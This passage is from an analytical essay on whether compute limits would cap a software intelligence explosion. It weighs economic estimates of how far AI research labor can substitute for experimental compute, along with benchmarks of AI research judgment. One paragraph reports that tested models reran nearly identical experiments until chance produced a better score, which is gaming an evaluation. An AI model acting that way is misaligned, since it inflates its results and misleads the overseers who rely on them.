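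The best reply is that a lab still has to decide how to use the chips once they arrive. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million by using a megawatt to serve customers. Using it for research instead could cost the lab three to five times the price in its accounts in lost revenue. Valuing research compute by this lost revenue would raise a ratio of compute spending to researcher pay from 3 to 10 or more. That is probably too high, because customers might not buy all the extra capacity at today's prices, but it suggests that the accounts can understate the value of research compute as well as overstate it.

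Dylan Patel thinks that labs use about 60% of their compute for research and development, and that they have recently been increasing that share. The evidence is that Anthropic's monthly revenue gains have leveled off while it keeps adding compute, though weaker demand could produce the same pattern. If Patel is right, labs must think that a little more research compute is worth losing a lot of revenue. That supports the claim about small increases but doesn't show whether there is a ceiling.

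Labs may also misjudge what each input adds. Cunningham and colleagues point out that cost shares would still reflect what the labs believe. Those beliefs deserve some weight because they come from people who run thousands of experiments, but mainly when they concern small changes like those these people have seen.

### AI researchers in the compute budget

The most serious problem is that AI systems now do some of the research, and labs pay for that work as compute. Imagine a lab that spends $60 million on compute for experiments and $40 million on researchers, a compute-to-staff ratio of 1.5. It then replaces half of the researchers with AI agents that do the same work and cost $20 million to run. The lab now spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on staff, a ratio of 4. Experiments still take 60% of the budget and cognitive labor still takes 40%, but anyone who looked only at the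 ratio would conclude that cognitive labor had become less important.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute as a source of AI research labor that can take over human tasks. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could still hold progress back. Heavy compute spending supports the bottleneck argument only if it goes to experiments, because an increase in compute for AI labor is a sign of automation.

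Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what labs spend on running AI systems for research, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% at the start. The current share could be 5% or 50%.

This problem mostly doesn't affect older figures. Cunningham and colleagues think that growth in this use of compute was probably small before coding agents became common, so OpenAI's large research compute bill in 2024 must have been mostly for experiments and training. The ratio will become harder to interpret as labs automate more of their research. A lab that automated all of it would have no researchers to pay, so its compute-to-pay ratio would be infinite even if experiments took only a tenth of its budget.

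## Can more or better research labor make up for limited compute?

In small experiments, better judgment already replaces some compute. Nobody knows how far this holds for experiments close to the size of the largest models. The first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute from labs' own choices finds that they are either substitutes or complements, depending on whether the size of experiments is assumed to matter.

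### An estimate from four labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether research labor can make up for limited compute. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for parts of the period from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. For each one, they estimated the lab's headcount, average wage, research compute and the price it paid for compute.

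The method relies on how labs respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimizes its costs buys more compute per employee, and the elasticity of substitution measures how much more. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity is 1, the lab buys ten times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget stays the same. That share rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

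In the first version of their model, Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. A lab with that elasticity would respond to the tenfold price fall by buying about 380 times as much compute per employee.

The second version counts experiments near the size of frontier models instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments a lab can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor and experiments are perfect complements, so extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

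An invented example shows why the answer depends on whether compute is measured in raw quantity or in full-scale experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the lab's training runs grow a thousandfold, so one full-scale experiment costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. If the lab buys 380 times as much compute per employee, that looks like a very large response to cheaper chips. But each employee has only 0.38 times as many full-scale experiments as before, which is a mild response to a hundredfold price rise and implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

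Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each version of the estimate. The version that uses raw compute has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, and the estimate changes completely.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected. If it changed over time, both could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second "could be badly wrong" because it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as fixed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so training compute automatically explains most of the variation, and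 the relative price of labor has little left to explain except headcount.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include product and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the model treats all employees as equally skilled. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in every check they ran, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labor weak complements. For a lab that spends 75% of its research budget on compute, an elasticity of 0.89 limits research output to about 11 times today's level.

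In Whitfill and Wu's theory, a software intelligence explosion is plausible if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1 and returns to research are high enough. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion happens only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier to find. Under that condition, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

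### What cheaper chips should have done to budgets

A rougher test uses only the trend in budgets. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers, and labs use much more of it. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep learning boom. If compute and labor are complements, the fall in compute's relative price should have reduced its share of costs. With r = −0.4, the manufacturing value used earlier, a hundredfold fall in that price would cut a ratio of compute spending to researcher pay from 3 to 0.8.

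The simplest bottleneck theory, in which raw compute and labor are strong complements, looks wrong because it predicts a fall in compute's share of spending, and there is no clear sign of one. Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share of development costs barely changed from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the share going to wages declined, though their assumption about research compute affects that result. Compute's share of Anthropic's operating expenses has fallen since 2024, but that figure includes compute for customers and covers less than three years.

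The near-frontier version has not been ruled out. On this view, labs buy large experiments, which have become more expensive because frontier models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. When one of two complements becomes more expensive, its share of the budget rises. This version therefore predicts a steady or rising compute share, as does the view that raw compute and labor are substitutes.

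If training runs stopped growing while chips kept getting cheaper, large experiments would become cheaper, and the change in compute's share of spending would indicate whether compute and labor are complements or substitutes. The share should fall if they are complements and keep rising if they are substitutes. A lab could observe this in its own accounts if it separated the compute it uses for experiments from the compute it uses to run AI researchers.

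### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson, who calculated the sixfold cap from manufacturing data in a 2025 essay for Forethought, argues in the same essay that compute probably wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. He thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, or an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1. Estimates of r from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on compute and labor, those estimates would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

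Davidson gives several reasons to distrust those estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most also measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs, and estimates of the elasticity rise. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks, while a factory may need years.

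The estimates also cover only the number of workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers matched its best employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern researchers' ability, which the manufacturing data leave out.

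His main argument starts from what researchers could actually do with abundant cognitive labor:

- They could test ideas in smaller experiments and design each experiment to reveal more.
- They could watch experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early.
- They could make every part of the software more efficient, which frees compute for further experiments.
- They could look for advances that need few heavy experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models.

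Given these options, Davidson finds a cap below ten times today's pace implausible and one below thirty doubtful. He works backward from those speeds to get his range for r, so the range reflects his judgment about how fast research could go. The range also depends on giving labor and compute equal weights. If compute has a weight of 75%, as in the earlier example, r = −0.2 gives a cap of only about 4 times today's pace instead of 32. Anyone using that weight would have to either move r closer to zero to keep Davidson's speeds or accept the lower cap.

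Even within Davidson's range, the choice of r matters fairly early. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labor multiplies progress by 2.8 if r = −0.2 and by 3.2 if r approaches 0. A thousandfold increase multiplies it by 10 and 32, respectively. Davidson treats such differences as minor until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, when the multipliers are 20 and 316.

He gives a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) in less than a year, without more hardware.

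### Do experiments have to be large?

Davidson also denies that the scarce input is fixed. Researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them use the same chips to run more experiments on models of a given ability.

Skeptics can answer that the useful experiments are large, taking perhaps 1% of a lab's compute each. A more efficient algorithm doesn't let the lab run more of these, because the lab also uses the algorithm in its final training run and gets a more capable frontier model. Some questions may be impossible to study on a small model. Researchers would have struggled to develop today's reasoning models by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2, since it's hard to tell whether a training method improves reasoning when the model can barely reason. This is the most convincing version of the bottleneck view, because it explains why labs keep buying compute and why talented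 researchers can't easily do without it.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has dropped over ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But researchers are limited by their own lab's compute, so the relevant measure is each lab's research compute divided by the compute of its own training runs. Whitfill and Wu had to assume this ratio was constant.

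A lab could also make its final training runs smaller. If they were ten times smaller, the same research compute would be enough for ten times as many experiments at close to full scale. The lab would give up the benefits of scale for a while, which makes sense only if its AI researchers find improvements fast enough to compensate.

### A lab with slow researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland instead imagine a lab with much less cognitive labor. Their "NormalCorp" resembles a future frontier lab, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. "SlowCorp" has 800, none better than today's median, working for one week. "AutomatedCorp" has 200,000, all world-class, working for 50 years. All three can use the same total amount of compute. The differences in working time represent differences in how fast the researchers think.

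Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If losing so much labor slows progress at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by roughly the same factor. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's researchers happen to be just good enough that further improvement stops helping.

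Complementarity is one possible explanation. With equal weights and r = −0.4, a hundredfold cut in labor slows research about 26-fold, but a hundredfold increase speeds it up only 3.9-fold. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this possibility to a wheat farm, which would lose far more from having a hundredth of its water than it would gain from having a hundred times as much. If labs have balanced compute and staff sensibly, a large cut in labor could likewise slow research far more than an equally large increase would speed it up.

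Greenblatt doubts that this makes much difference, because research compute has grown by seven orders of magnitude without running into a narrow range where labor and compute happen to balance, and because labs can't get much faster employees by paying more. The near-frontier theory weakens the first point, because the number of large experiments may have changed far less than raw compute.

SlowCorp is also a flawed example because labs have developed their methods for the staff and chips they have. A sudden loss of labor would therefore do more damage than a permanent shortage to which they had adapted. The example helps expose inconsistent guesses, but it can't replace a measurement of how research output changes with labor.

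### Judgment measured against compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this on a small scale by testing how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It used eight open-ended research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only described experiments. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran each one on a single H100 chip, with a budget of 40 hours of chip time. The 24 recruited experts worked with the same agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

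Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Frontier models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

These results are hard to reconcile with perfect complements, because a researcher who reaches the same score with less than half the compute has replaced compute with judgment. The results don't rule out a ceiling, since inputs with an elasticity of substitution of, say, 0.7 can still partly replace each other. The models' final scores, regardless of the compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. So far, better judgment has greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given result but has raised the best achievable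 result more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking by the same model saves experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting. It began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include no efficiency gain. Labs can also skip experiments whose results they can predict reliably. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of experiments. The best have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

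The scale is tiny, though. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours on one chip cost $100. The tasks also provide a clear score, usually within ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Nothing in the test resembles an experiment near the frontier, so the test can't show whether researchers must run large experiments. It also leaves out choosing which problems to work on.

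An AI model classified 540 official submissions for Jaffe and Sherburn, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either. Most submissions combined known methods, which evidently saves compute on tasks like these but might not sustain an explosion. If the trend carried over to frontier research, it would raise one forecasting model's probability of an explosion driven by research judgment alone from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation.

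### When the task is less tidy

AI models do worse when they have to come up with the research themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the *TasteVal* budget, to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. The best result, from Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gains after adjusting for slower training, and Sol seems to have got there by copying earlier methods. Both models used some of their compute to repeat nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. More compute didn't make up for weak ideas, which also suggests that compute and research labor are complements.

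Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found similar habits in newer models. None of the six she tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. An earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, included graphic design and project planning, so the scores are weak evidence about experimental compute. But a model that relies on its first idea isn't doing the extra thinking that, on Davidson's account, would make each experiment more useful.

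Two other studies examined the choice of what to test. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments based on recent language-processing papers. The models' top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors valued most more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke couldn't show that this ranking beat taking whichever experiment the model wrote down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that human researchers later published in the same fields. The models were better at finding the directions people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. A proposal that differs from human researchers' work isn't always wrong, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of poor judgment than a failed experiment would be.

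### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Some labs already have to manage with much less compute than their competitors. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and examines how labs with less compute keep up.

One way researchers can make up for limited compute is to copy other labs' advances. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute, and a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Another way is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold.

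Both methods save the poorer lab compute by using results that a richer lab has already paid for. A follower can stay close this way, but a lab at the frontier, where a software intelligence explosion would most likely begin, has no lab ahead of it to copy.

The remaining way to make up for limited compute is to invent better algorithms, and only this one tests whether labor can replace compute. A shortage gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has produced notable innovations. Epoch AI still expects labs with more compute to innovate faster. It concludes that efficiency probably can't close a tenfold compute gap, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might. The effect of compute is again hard to separate from that of talent, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even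 after adjusting for the cost of living.
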